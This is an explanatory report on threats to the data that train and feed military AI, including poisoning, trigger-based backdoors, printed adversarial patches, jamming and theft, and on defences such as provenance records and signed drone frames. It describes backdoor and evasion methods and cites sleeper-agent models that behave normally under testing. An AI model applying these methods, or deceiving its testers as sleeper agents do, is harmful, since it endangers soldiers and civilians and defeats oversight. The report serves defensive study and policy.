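# Securing the Military AI Data Chain Against Manipulation

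## The military data chain and the ways data can be attacked

The military data chain is the path that data follow from the sensor or person that creates them to the commander or machine that acts on them. Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to plan supplies, predict vehicle breakdowns, sort intelligence and find targets. Much of this software relies on machine learning. For example, engineers give an algorithm many pictures labeled "tank", and it adjusts itself until it can identify tanks in new pictures. The result of this training is called a model. A model depends on both the data used to train it and the new data it receives in service, so an enemy who can alter, block or steal those data can gain some influence over what the system does without touching its code.

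In *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Lydia Kostopoulos (2019) observed that international talks on military machine learning had focused far more on algorithms than on data. Her paper is a short primer for non-technical readers, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research body in Geneva. UNIDIR (2026) has since listed data practices among six priority themes for its roundtable on AI, security and ethics.

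### The four stages

Kostopoulos divides the chain into creation, collection, organisation and use. People and machines both play a part at every stage.

| Stage | What people may do | What machines may do |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Take a picture | Record sensor readings, or log who signed in to a computer |
| Collection | Search satellite images and save the useful ones | Scan for certain images and store them |
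| Organisation | Decide how to arrange the data and which are worth processing | Sort the data within set limits and objectives |
| Use | Decide what the data are for and set the limits | Analyse, recommend and, to a growing extent, decide |

Kostopoulos writes that people play their largest role in using data, though they could hand more of that role to machines. Their influence on how data are organised is easier to overlook. She gives the example of an analyst who has learned that certain air manoeuvres are a form of deception, and who then codes every such manoeuvre as deception. Some are not, so the data contain errors that no enemy introduced.

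The primer's four stages are coarse. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper by UNIDIR researchers Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément for the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists eleven separate data practices, including cleaning, labelling, archiving and deletion. It also lists storage and transfer, which the primer doesn't treat as separate stages because they recur between all the others. That omission matters for security because a file is often exposed to intruders while it is on a server or moving between servers.

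### One drone image, from the camera to the screen

Suppose a drone films a country road with a military truck on it, and follow a single frame of the video.

The camera turns light into pixels, and the drone's software attaches a time and a position to each frame. The truck's crew can interfere before the camera captures a frame by hanging a net over the truck, painting it, or parking a wooden dummy in its place. Someone with a radio transmitter can also spoof the drone's navigation by sending a false signal that its receiver accepts as real. The frame will then carry the wrong coordinates.

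A radio link carries the frame to the ground, where a person or a program decides whether to keep it. An enemy can jam the link, or break into the network and replace the frame with another picture. Some frames come from other sources. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian firms that train small models on data from their own battlefield operations or from social media, where anyone, including an enemy, can post.

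Staff or contractors then organise the material. They cut the video into still images, discard the blurred ones, draw a box around the truck and label it "military truck". The model learns from these labels, so anyone who can edit them can teach it something false without altering the images. Kostopoulos gives the example of a change that makes a model treat ambulances and hospitals as valid targets. An intruder could also move the boxes or delete every frame taken at night.

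The frame now joins a training set, which may hold millions of others. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine) describes a platform called Avengers Labs with 5 million annotated battlefield frames, most of them from DELTA, the country's combat-management system. One false frame among 5 million will rarely matter much, so an attacker needs many false frames or well-chosen ones. The effects of a successful attack could spread beyond Ukraine. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Britain may use the same data for target identification and for decision-support software, which gives commanders assessments or recommendations.

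Attackers can also target the model itself during training. Someone with access to the training computers can change its internal settings directly or supply a ready-made model that already contains a fault.

Finally, the finished model analyses new video. It marks an object such as a truck, gives a confidence score and passes the result on. In Ukraine this can take as little as 2.2 seconds, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, and DELTA shows enemy and friendly positions on a live map on soldiers' phones, tablets and laptops. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes an early version of the US military's programme for analysing drone video with AI, in which a separate tool calculated and displayed each object's coordinates. An attacker who corrupted only those coordinates could make a correctly identified truck appear in the wrong place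 on the commander's map.

Deliberate errors of this kind are hard to tell from ordinary ones. The Ukrainian system detects 70% of enemy targets, according to the ministry's figures, so its users already expect it to miss nearly a third, and one more missed truck does not prove an attack.

### Poisoning

Kostopoulos describes three kinds of attack on data: poisoning, denial of data and espionage. Each damages one of the properties that security specialists try to preserve. Poisoning damages integrity, the property that data are accurate, complete and free of unauthorized changes.

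Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, studied the poisoning of models that detect military vehicles. *AutoDetect*, their paper, distinguishes attacks that falsify labels from attacks that leave the labels correct and subtly alter the images. Attackers who can reach only the raw images must use the second kind, and their changes must be invisible to human reviewers yet strong enough to affect training. A vehicle detector can also fail in more ways than a program that only classifies images, because it has to find each object as well as classify it. An attacker may want it to give the wrong class or location, report many vehicles that are not there, or report nothing.

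If crude poisoning makthe model fail on every truck, its developers will notice when they test it. A backdoor avoids this because it is hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a chosen signal, the trigger. In the drone example, an attacker might add a small chequered square to some of the pictures of trucks and remove the "military truck" label from those pictures alone. The model learns to ignore trucks that carry the square. It passes its tests because the test pictures contain no squares. Months later, a crew fixes a printed square to the roof of a real truck, and the model misses it. Liezenga and colleagues consider this the most likely form of poisoning in a military setting, since nobody has to break into the drone's camera to activate the backdoor. In their trial, however, the attack worked only after they had poisoned a substantial share of the data.

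### Evasion, which the primer counts as poisoning

Evasion means changing the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong answer, and it can work even if the training data is perfect. Kostopoulos does not separate evasion from poisoning, and her example of poisoning is actually evasion: researchers put stickers on a stop sign, and a neural network of the kind that might steer a car no longer recognised it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard list of terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies the same research as evasion. It sorts attacks by when they happen, with poisoning during training and evasion after the model's release.

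The distinction between poisoning and evasion matters because they call for different defences. Searching the training set for tampered pictures will not find a sticker that an attacker prints after the model is trained. An evader needs access only to the scene in front of the camera, not to anyone's computers. A backdoor attack requires access to the training data to plant the backdoor and to the later scene to trigger it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it is the only attack in the research literature that requires both.

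*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested evasion against YOLOv3, an older but widely used detector, which the researchers had adapted to overhead pictures of cars. They pasted a pattern into images on a computer and repeatedly altered it to lower the detector's confidence that it had found an object, penalising colours that a printer cannot reproduce. They then printed the pattern at roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres, laid it on car roofs and filmed from about 40 metres up. On a side street, the detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In one car-park test in direct sun, about half the confidence remained. Strips around the car had done better than the roof pattern in the computer trials, where they cut confidence by 85.5%, but when printed and tested outdoors they left 43% of it in one test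 and 75% in another.

These figures come from civilian cars and one ageing detector, so they are weak evidence about any particular military system. They do show that evasion can survive printing, distance and sunlight. Object detectors generally resist tiny changes to pixels better than image classifiers do, according to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), and the patches that do work tend to have strong contrasts that a person would notice. A human analyst watching the video might well question such a patch on a truck's roof, but software like the Ukrainian system, which handles 100,000 video streams a month, exists partly because people do not have time to watch that much footage.

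Poisoning and evasion can overlap in practice, which partly justifies the primer's grouping. Ukraine keeps adding new material from the field to its dataset. If today's model misses a disguised truck and a hurried annotator then labels the frame as an empty road, the mislabeled frame enters the training data for the next version.

### Denial of data and espionage

Denial of data damages availability by keeping authorised people and systems from getting data when they need them. Kostopoulos names two methods, jamming and noise. Jamming stops the signal, so the drone's video never arrives. In a noise attack, the enemy uses false signals to flood the sensors with meaningless data, which overloads the software or confuses its results. Noise and poisoning both involve false data, but a noise attack can succeed even when everyone knows it is happening.

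Espionage damages confidentiality, the property that only authorised people can read the data. A thief who copies the truck pictures doesn't alter them, so the model works as before. But Kostopoulos points out that stolen training data and labels can later help an enemy anticipate how a weapon's algorithm will react to a given input, and choose which part of the data chain to attack next.

An attack is "white-box" if the attacker knows everything about the model and "black-box" if he can only submit inputs and watch the results. Woo and Lee worked under white-box conditions, so they could refine their pattern against the detector they meant to fool. An enemy army would not normally have that access, but with a stolen training set it can train a substitute model and refine a pattern against that, measuring the drop in confidence after each adjustment. The printed pattern will often cause the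 same mistake in the real model. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which different models trained for the same task had similar boundaries between classes, so that an input that crosses the boundary in one model crosses it in the other.

A substitute model is not as good for an attacker as the original. In the speech-recognition experiments of *TransferBreaker* (2026), the attacker had the target's training data, design and settings and knew which defence was in use, so the two models differed only in the random element of training. The attack came close to white-box conditions but did not reach them. It is unclear whether the gap is as wide for vehicle detectors, and the defence in these experiments was designed specifically to stop attacks from carrying over from one model to another.

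A stolen dataset also helps with poisoning. The thief can see how annotators draw boxes and word labels, and make false examples that match. He can also see which subjects have few examples, perhaps trucks in snow, and add false examples where few correct ones will outweigh them. Even without stealing the files, attackers can extract some information about training data just by querying the model. Ukrainian developers build models small enough to run on a drone's own chip, so an enemy who recovers a downed drone may also get its model.

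### Provenance, hashes and signatures

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled them and what was changed. It matters most when the user of the data did not collect them. DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, a labelling company in Virginia, has added a large collection of Ukrainian drone video to the datasets it offers for training AI. Ukrainska Pravda's *Over half a million hours of drone footage* (2026) notes that the company gave no details of where the footage came from. The company may have good security reasons for this, and customers may learn more in private. But a customer without the record cannot tell how many people handled a given frame.

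Two cryptographic tools make such records harder to falsify. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends both.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and a change to a single pixel gives a different one. The drone unit can calculate the hash of the truck picture when it stores the picture, and an engineer can calculate it again a year later. If the two codes differ, the file has changed. The hash does not show who changed the file or why, and an intruder who can replace both the picture and the stored code will escape notice.

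A digital signature closes that gap. The signer's computer combines the hash with a secret key to produce a second code, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer signed this exact file. An intruder without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered picture. Even cropping the picture changes its hash, so legitimate edits need new signatures too. The NSA therefore advises that whoever revises the data sign the revision, and that the database keep each lasting change as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one.

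Neither tool verifies that the picture is accurate. If the drone filmed a wooden truck and an honest annotator labelled it "military truck", the hash will still match, the signature will be valid and the record of provenance will be complete. Cryptography protects data only from the moment somebody signs them, so it also preserves earlier errors, such as a staged scene or an annotator's mistake.

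### The question for governments

Kostopoulos ends her primer with questions for policymakers. In the last question, which she leaves unanswered, she expects adversaries to target data and asks what concrete actions governments must take "to strengthen information security at all points of the data chain" so that nobody can manipulate or compromise the data.

There are four main approaches to protecting military data from manipulation. The first is to secure every stage of the chain with signatures, provenance records and tight access control, much as the NSA and its partners recommend. The second is for governments to control the suppliers that collect, label and store military data, so that they answer to the state that depends on them. The third is to assume that some of the data are already corrupted, and to design models and command procedures that can cope. The fourth is to put speed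 and sharing first, on the reasoning that an army gains more from sharing fresh data widely than it loses through added exposure. Ukraine has taken a step in this direction by opening Avengers Labs to vetted defence companies and partner countries.

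## Why armed forces treat data as a high-value target, and what the record shows

Armed forces attack what their enemies depend on, and those that adopt AI come to depend on data. In *The Data Is the Target*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Probasco (2026) expects militaries to keep attacking bases, ships and tanks, but also to attack the networks, data centres, undersea cables and data behind AI decision-making.

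Good military data are also hard to replace. In *From Data to Victory*, Goldman and Grossman (2026) describe the shortage of good data as a fundamental limit on military AI. They point out that developers who train models to write code can find plenty of examples online and easily check whether an answer works, while military developers have no such supply. A drone unit can film an empty road any day, but it may wait months for another clear picture of an enemy truck under a new kind of netting.

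### One change can affect many systems

A saboteur who changes the labels in a shared set of drone footage can harm more systems than one who disables a tank, because the error may carry over into every model trained on that footage. An intruder at Ukraine's Avengers Labs could therefore affect products that several firms built separately.

Foundation models, the large general models that other organisations adapt to particular tasks, can extend the reach of an attack further. Only a handful of companies build them, and ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, warns that a vulnerability in one can therefore spread to the software built on it. The US military's Maven Smart System, which was reportedly used to recommend hundreds of targets in Iran, incorporates one such model, Anthropic's Claude, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. An attacker who got harmful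 material into the training data of such a model would not need to know in advance which armies would use it.

Poisoned shared data will not necessarily compromise every model trained on them, because developers clean the data, mix them with their own and train in different ways. If a backdoor needs a large share of poisoned data, as the one in the TNO trial did, a firm with many frames of its own might dilute an attack that would succeed against a firm with few.

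### Damage can stay hidden until battle

Data poisoning gives no visible warning, unlike a missile strike on a fuel depot, where the owner sees the fire and starts repairs. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for the Israeli research institute INSS, contrasts poisoning with propaganda and deepfakes, which work only if people look at them. The user of a poisoned model may never see the manipulated material, only its later effects on the model's answers.

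An attacker can also choose when an attack takes effect. Goldman and Grossman imagine two opposing forces that both use AI to write intelligence assessments. One builds a more powerful model, and the other poisons the data it uses and hides malicious code in the computers that run it, to be activated when fighting starts. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists a related danger, "sleeper agents", which are models tampered with so that they behave normally during testing. Researchers have produced sleeper agents in experiments with leading AI models. IAPS calls an effect on military operations plausible, which is a fair judgement from laboratory evidence.

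Concealment also has drawbacks for the attacker. He usually cannot confirm that the poisoning has worked, as he could by counting destroyed tanks, and a model he corrupts in peacetime may be out of service by the time war begins. A truck detector that an army retrains every few weeks on new footage is harder to target. A commander would be unwise to plan an offensive around a backdoor he has never been able to test.

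### Attacks can be cheap and deniable

The weaker side does not need AI of its own to interfere with an enemy's, while the defender has to search everything for signs of interference. Jonathan Kwik, an international law researcher in The Hague, writes in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024) that a 3D printer and a talented technical team may be enough to fool an enemy's recognition software.

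Blame is hard to assign because an error such as a missed truck does not by itself show that an enemy caused it. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) reports on a study that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Participants in the study's workshop thought that complex AI systems would make plausible deniability easier.

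But how easy it is to poison data depends on which data the attacker wants to reach. Anyone can publish a web page that a developer may later collect. Closed military datasets are harder to reach, and Kunertova notes that cyberattacks on AI require prior intelligence about the right datasets and processing centres. Claims that poisoning is easy are often based on open-web data, while the most alarming scenarios concern closed weapons programmes.

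### Stolen data help an enemy predict a system

Attackers can use a stolen training set to build a substitute model and to find out what the original model was not trained on. According to Kunertova, most military models are trained on synthetic data or data from earlier wars, which may not match the current war, and attackers can exploit features of the new battlefield that are missing from the training data. Without a copy of that data, they have to guess which features those are.

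Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gains even more because they can run the model themselves. Kunertova advises NATO to keep its sensitive AI assets opaque to adversaries for this reason, among others. That is difficult when contractors hold copies. The Asser Institute points out that developers sometimes outsource labelling and some use open-source data without checking that it is safe.

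### Mixing secret and public sources widens exposure

Armies combine data from different sources because it works. In 2007 the US National Security Agency began running a system in Iraq called Real Time Regional Gateway. According to Goldman and Grossman, it merged intercepted communications with satellite images, material from raids and reports from the ground. Processing the data in Iraq cut the time it took to reach troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes. Maven goes further and draws on data brokers and social media as well as the military's own drones and sensors, according to the Brennan Center.

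Each added source gives an enemy another way to manipulate the system. An enemy has to break into a military database to alter an intercepted message stored there, but can alter what the system reads on social media just by posting. As Probasco summarizes it, the more data such a system holds, the more useful and the more exposed it is. Once the software has merged its sources, an officer who reads "military truck, high confidence" may not know whether the confidence comes from a drone's camera or an anonymous account, and may trust the public material more than it deserves because it is combined with secret material.

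### Which attacks experts think likely

These reasons explain why data are attractive, but they do not show that poisoning is the attack to expect. The experts whom Kunertova interviewed, and those at her workshop, named four actions as the most likely against military AI:

- blinding the sensors on surveillance platforms;
- spreading misinformation that confuses algorithms because it fits no pattern;
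- cutting undersea cables;
- spying in suppliers' laboratories.

Poisoning training data is not on the list, although Kunertova discusses it elsewhere in her study. The experts also judged people to be more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power, because people fall for phishing and lose skills that they hand to machines. This judgment is the opinion of a closed group rather than a count of attacks. It is still believable, because an enemy who wants to hide a truck from a drone tonight will find it much easier to dazzle the camera than to reach the dataset that trained the drone's software. Kunertova concludes more broadly that military AI brings no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that it changes how much an army loses when the system fails.

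### The proposal to poison adversaries' data

A country's reasons for protecting its own data are also reasons to attack its enemy's. Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, and Grossman write that a military's offensive options include poisoning an adversary's data, infiltrating its computers and weakening its models.

The Lieber Institute at West Point published *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) on its site Articles of War. In it, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of adversaries' military AI, in peacetime if necessary. An enemy drone that classifies military vehicles might then misidentify American ones.

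He thinks the most reliable method would be to use a compromised engineer who works on the adversary's system, though he also calls this the hardest and riskiest. Agents could place bad data through a foreign laboratory, a defence contractor or a data repository. They could plant a backdoor or make many small changes over time so that no single batch looks suspicious.

Conti finds the domestic legal authority in Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the US openly acknowledging its role. The president must approve such an operation in a formal finding, and the government must notify Congress. Intelligence agencies would lead, with technical help from the Department of Defense.

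He says poisoning may make misidentification statistically more likely, but rejects the claim that it would "ensure misidentification". He also expects the attacker to benefit from doubt, because an army that distrusts its targeting software may go back to slower human methods.

The two benefits conflict. A hidden flaw works as long as nobody suspects it, but doubt spreads only once people notice that something is wrong, and then they start looking for the cause. Conti's claim that poisoning is low-cost is also weak, because recruiting an engineer inside a Chinese or Russian weapons programme is among the most expensive and dangerous things an intelligence service can attempt.

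He concedes that the United States is itself particularly vulnerable to data poisoning, because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets. He argues that it should therefore build defences alongside offensive capabilities, since adversaries are developing the technique anyway. A sceptic could answer that the country with the most AI in service has the most to lose if poisoning becomes normal.

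### Whether poisoning before a war is lawful

Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, discuss the international law on cyber sabotage in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, using the example of an American operation against the data that China uses to develop AI. They know of no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, much as with espionage. Such an operation could still break other rules, and they test it against two of them.

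Corn and Jensen think that poisoning data is unlikely to count as a use of force, which the UN Charter prohibits. China's research is very unlikely to count as an armed attack, so the United States could not justify sabotage as self-defence.

International law also prohibits intervention in another state's affairs. An act breaks this rule if it is coercive and concerns matters that the state is entitled to decide for itself. Whether a poisoning operation is coercive depends more on its purpose than on the type of data. If the United States corrupted the data to dictate China's actions or deprive China of a protected prerogative, the operation might be unlawful. Corn and Jensen say that the answer will vary from case to case and that there is little state practice to guide it. They conclude that a carefully designed operation could be lawful, but say they are not recommending one.

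Samuel White, of the National University of Singapore, covers similar ground in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) but is less comfortable with it. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to spare civilians, but it applies only once a conflict exists. Poisoning mostly happens earlier, and the law does not cover it retroactively if the harm appears during the war. White compares poisoning data with contaminating an armoured vehicle's petrol, which has limited effects on civilians. Corrupted data can spread because military and civilian organisations reuse and share datasets, and its effects may be impossible to remove completely once a model has learned from it.

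White tries to fill the gap with the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision under which humanitarian principles protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. He admits that the orthodox reading confines it to armed conflict, and that even a wider reading would neither supply precise rules nor help identify the culprit. For now, restraint in peacetime depends more on governments' own policies than on settled law.

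### Civilians and misdirected weapons

Kwik's article describes a fictional massacre. An occupying army guards a town with AI-controlled guns, and its opponent hands out toy turtles at the market. A pattern on the shells causes the AI to misidentify the toys as rifles, and the guns fire on the people carrying them. The technique is real. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a turtle that Google's image classifier persistently identified as a rifle, even when they turned it over.

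If a hacker takes control of a drone and fires its weapons, the legal duties of an attacker pass to him. But the people who hand out the turtles never control the guns, so when civilians are attacked, each army can say that the other was responsible. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) proposes deciding which side bears the duties by what the deceiver knew and intended. An army that hands out the turtles in order to get civilians killed has itself attacked them, which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids.

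The law is less clear in other cases. Soldiers might wear glasses that make a tank's software classify them as Red Cross staff. Betraying an enemy's trust in protected status is called perfidy and is unlawful, but lawyers have not settled whether a soldier can commit it against a machine. With decision-support software, a person makes the final choice, so a court might also have to decide whether following the corrupted advice was reasonable.

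Conti's answer to the danger is to design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. For example, a backdoor that makes an enemy drone ignore American trucks with a painted square on the roof would protect the crews and do little to endanger anyone else. If the attacker instead swaps thousands of labels between military and civilian trucks, the drone will miss some American vehicles, but it may also strike delivery drivers. Conti expects some adversaries to keep using a degraded system if it still destroys things, in which case civilians would suffer much of the harm. He also warns that an adversary who found evidence of tampering could blame the United States for the deaths.

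A late discovery of that kind could be dangerous between nuclear powers. Kunertova's participants thought that governments respond to the target, the damage and the casualties, whether or not AI was involved. They also thought that the speed and opacity of AI raise the risk of escalation by mistake. There is little research on this. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, observes that proposals for governing military AI rarely address how attacks on that AI could threaten strategic stability.

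### What Chinese and Russian sources suggest

Chinese strategists write about "intelligentized warfare", in which AI supports command, information processing and planning. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, reports that analyses from the People's Liberation Army emphasise data fusion, the merging of many sources into one picture. An army that plans to fight this way has reason to protect its own data and disrupt an opponent's, but this is an inference from its plans and does not show that it has a doctrine of data poisoning. Even direct statements would need to be read with care. The security company Recorded Future (2025) studied Chinese military media, academic papers, patents and procurement records on generative AI in intelligence work, and cautioned that such sources do not necessarily represent official policy.

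Conti writes that China and Russia are developing defences that verify datasets and detect anomalies in them. In discussing Russia, Kunertova emphasises signals more than datasets. She describes an effort to combine electronic warfare with drones, hypersonic missiles and low-yield nuclear weapons in a single strike system.

American commanders are preparing for subtler attacks. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has said that a key challenge is protecting databases and intelligence systems from future enemy AI agents that could change information unnoticed, according to the Ukrainian news report *Американские военные больше не знают, чему верить* (РБК-Украина).

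### Jamming and deception in war

The public evidence is strongest for attacks on data in transit to a machine or its operator. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between Ukrainian drones and their pilots. Goldman and Grossman recount that by 2024 Ukraine was countering this with software. The pilot selects a target while the drone is still outside the jammers' range, then hands control to a vision model that follows the chosen patch of pixels from frame to frame and steers the drone into the target. In 2025 Russia regained an advantage by linking its drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect.

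Each of these countermeasures moved the weak point elsewhere. A drone that steers by its camera image doesn't need a radio link in its final approach, but it depends on the camera, so smoke, netting or a dummy truck may be more effective against it than before. The same contest is going on over sound. According to Kwik, Ukraine built acoustic sensors to find low-flying Russian drones, Russia made the drones quieter, and Ukraine adjusted its detection algorithms.

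Kunertova writes that GPS jamming and communications blackouts already shape the fighting in Ukraine, and treats spoofing as the other basic tool of electronic warfare. None of this is unique to AI, and armies used dummy vehicles long before computers could recognise them. The evidence from Ukraine shows that soldiers will attack any input to a sensor. That is relevant to data in use but reveals little about training sets.

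### Strikes on data centres

Predicted physical attacks on computing have now happened. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian strikes hit Amazon's cloud-computing facilities in the Gulf. Russia and Ukraine have also attacked data centres, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines each side's justifications.

ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that even a commercial data centre can become a military target if its use or purpose makes an effective contribution to military action. Armed forces increasingly run AI on the same infrastructure that supports civilian life, so a building may hold both a hospital's records and an army's drone footage. A strike on it denies data to both owners but does not falsify any, and a copy of the footage stored elsewhere would still be intact.

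It is well established that the strikes took place, but damage to a building does not show how much they disrupted any military AI system.

### The Pravda network and commercial chatbots

The best-known attempt to influence AI through public data comes from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov, an American trade publication, cites a study from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that describes a coordinated effort to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. In follow-up research, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite websites connected to the network.

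Those citations show that the material reaches users, but not whether a chatbot learned it in training or found it through a web search while answering. A web search leaves the model itself unchanged, and its operator can block the websites, but blocking them will not remove false claims the model learned in training.

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) states that the Atlantic Council's laboratory and the UK AI Security Institute have both published evidence of hostile content in the training data of widely used models. In the UK institute's joint study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, which ExecutiveGov also describes, the researchers planted 250 documents themselves. The experiment shows that the method can work, but it is not evidence that anyone else has used it.

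This can affect armed forces indirectly, though it is far from making a drone unable to recognise a truck. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that initially offered Google's Gemini, and its head, Pete Hegseth, directed all personnel to use it in their work. A staff officer who asks a commercial model about events in Ukraine may therefore receive an answer that the network has influenced.

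### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN revealed the episode in September, citing four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Military aircraft were already in the air when the operation stopped, before anyone boarded the ship. One source called the report "entirely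 false".

Some writers on data attacks cite this case, including Probasco, who uses it to illustrate the risk of combining different kinds of sources. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone tampered with the data, so the case should be recorded as an error, but it still shows what an attacker could exploit. A false conclusion passed from a chatbot into an official format, which made it look like any other intelligence report, and people acted on it. A planted document about the cargo could have taken the same route.

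### Poisoned military data and the problem of secrecy

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of poisoned military training data. Breaking Defense says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has already encountered the problem in its own systems. Kunertova's experts forecast espionage against military AI but do not list actual thefts.

Secrecy distorts any count of attacks on military data. A government that poisons an enemy's data under covert-action rules intends to keep its part hidden. The victim may also stay silent, because going public would reveal to the attacker that the poisoning had worked and to everyone else which system was unreliable. Sometimes neither side will know, because the attacker may never see the result and the victim may blame bad weather when its system misses a truck. Journalists can photograph a burning data centre, so the public record will lean towards physical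 attacks however common the other kinds are.

The lack of public reports does not prove that poisoning is widespread, since it could also mean that poisoning is rare, or that intelligence services have tried it and found that it seldom works.

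## The case for protecting every stage, starting with creation

Governments can decide to guard against data poisoning without knowing how common it is. The case for protecting every stage starts from the fact that a model gets its logic from its training data. The NSA and its partner agencies reason that an attacker who can manipulate the data can therefore also manipulate the system's logic.

The argument for protecting every stage is that people at each stage usually work with whatever they receive from the one before. If an intruder changes a truck's coordinates before the image reaches the archive, the archivist who signs the file certifies the wrong position. A flawless record from camera to archive is of little use if somebody can edit the labels afterwards.

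Few armies can afford to protect every frame of an empty road as carefully as a secret intercept. To limit the cost, the agencies recommend sorting data by sensitivity and matching the protection to it.

### The guidance of May 2025

Six bodies wrote *AI Data Security*: the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In its press release, the NSA (2025) singled out system owners in the Department of Defense, in national security systems and in the defence industry as intended readers. The document is also meant for civilian federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It gives non-binding advice under ten headings.

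| Practice | In outline |
|---|---|
| Reliable sources and provenance | Use trusted sources and log the path of the data through the system |
| Integrity checks | Compare hashes after storage and transfer |
| Digital signatures | Sign the original data and each revision |
| Trusted infrastructure | Adopt zero trust, a design that checks every request for data, even from inside the network |
| Classification and access control | Sort data by sensitivity and limit who can reach them |
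| Encryption | Make data unreadable to outsiders in storage, in transit and during processing |
| Secure storage | Use certified storage devices |
| Privacy-preserving techniques | Mask sensitive details, or train on separate datasets without pooling them |
| Secure deletion | Erase drives before reusing or discarding them |
| Risk assessment | Repeat it as threats change |

Encryption and secure deletion mainly keep data secret. Provenance records, hashes and signatures protect better against manipulation. The agencies want organisations to reapply them whenever new data or user feedback enters the model.

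The advice has to suit a power company as well as an air force, so it leaves out some military problems. The agencies tell organisations to sign original data, but they don't explain how a camera could do so in flight or what to do if the enemy captures the camera.

### Signing a frame inside the drone

Suppose that the drone filming the military truck can sign its own pictures. For frame 120, the camera joins five items: the compressed image, the time, the position, the device's identity number and the hash of frame 119. It then calculates a hash of the whole:

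h₁₂₀ = H(image₁₂₀ ‖ time₁₂₀ ‖ position₁₂₀ ‖ device ‖ h₁₁₉)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means "followed by". A protected chip signs h₁₂₀ with the drone's secret key. The drone's software can ask the chip for a signature but cannot read the key. The drone transmits the five items with the signature, and the ground station recalculates the hash and checks the signature against the drone's public key.

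| Change made after signing | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Someone paints out the truck | The signature fails |
| Someone alters the time or the coordinates | The signature fails |
| Someone substitutes another camera's video | The signature does not match this drone's public key |
| Someone removes frame 120 | Frame 121 contains a hash that matches no frame in the file |
| Someone inserts a frame from an earlier flight | The frame's own signature passes, but its hashes do not fit those around it |
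| Someone cuts off the last ten minutes | Every remaining frame passes, unless the drone also signs a closing record with the number of frames |
| Someone changes the label "military truck" | Nothing happens, because the label did not exist when the camera signed |

A weak radio link will drop frames even without enemy interference. Frame 121's signed data includes the hash of frame 120, so its signature remains valid if frame 120 never arrives. The station detects the gap, but until the drone lands with its full recording, it cannot determine whether the link failed or someone deleted the frame. If the station discarded every video with a gap, an enemy could make it lose a whole video by jamming part of it, so it makes more sense to mark the gap and keep the rest.

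The signing chip should sit as close to the image sensor as possible. If the ground station signs the frame, nothing protects it on the radio link. If the drone's main computer signs it, malicious software there can alter the frame before it is signed. Even with a chip inside the camera, someone who opens the drone can disconnect the sensor and feed the chip other images.

### When the enemy captures the drone

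When a military drone is shot down, the enemy may capture the keys stored on it. One-way attack drones are supposed to destroy themselves, but some will crash without exploding. A protected chip must also be cheap enough to lose with the drone. The US-made Hornet, which Ukraine uses, reportedly costs $6,000, according to *Zebra Trucks*, a report by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

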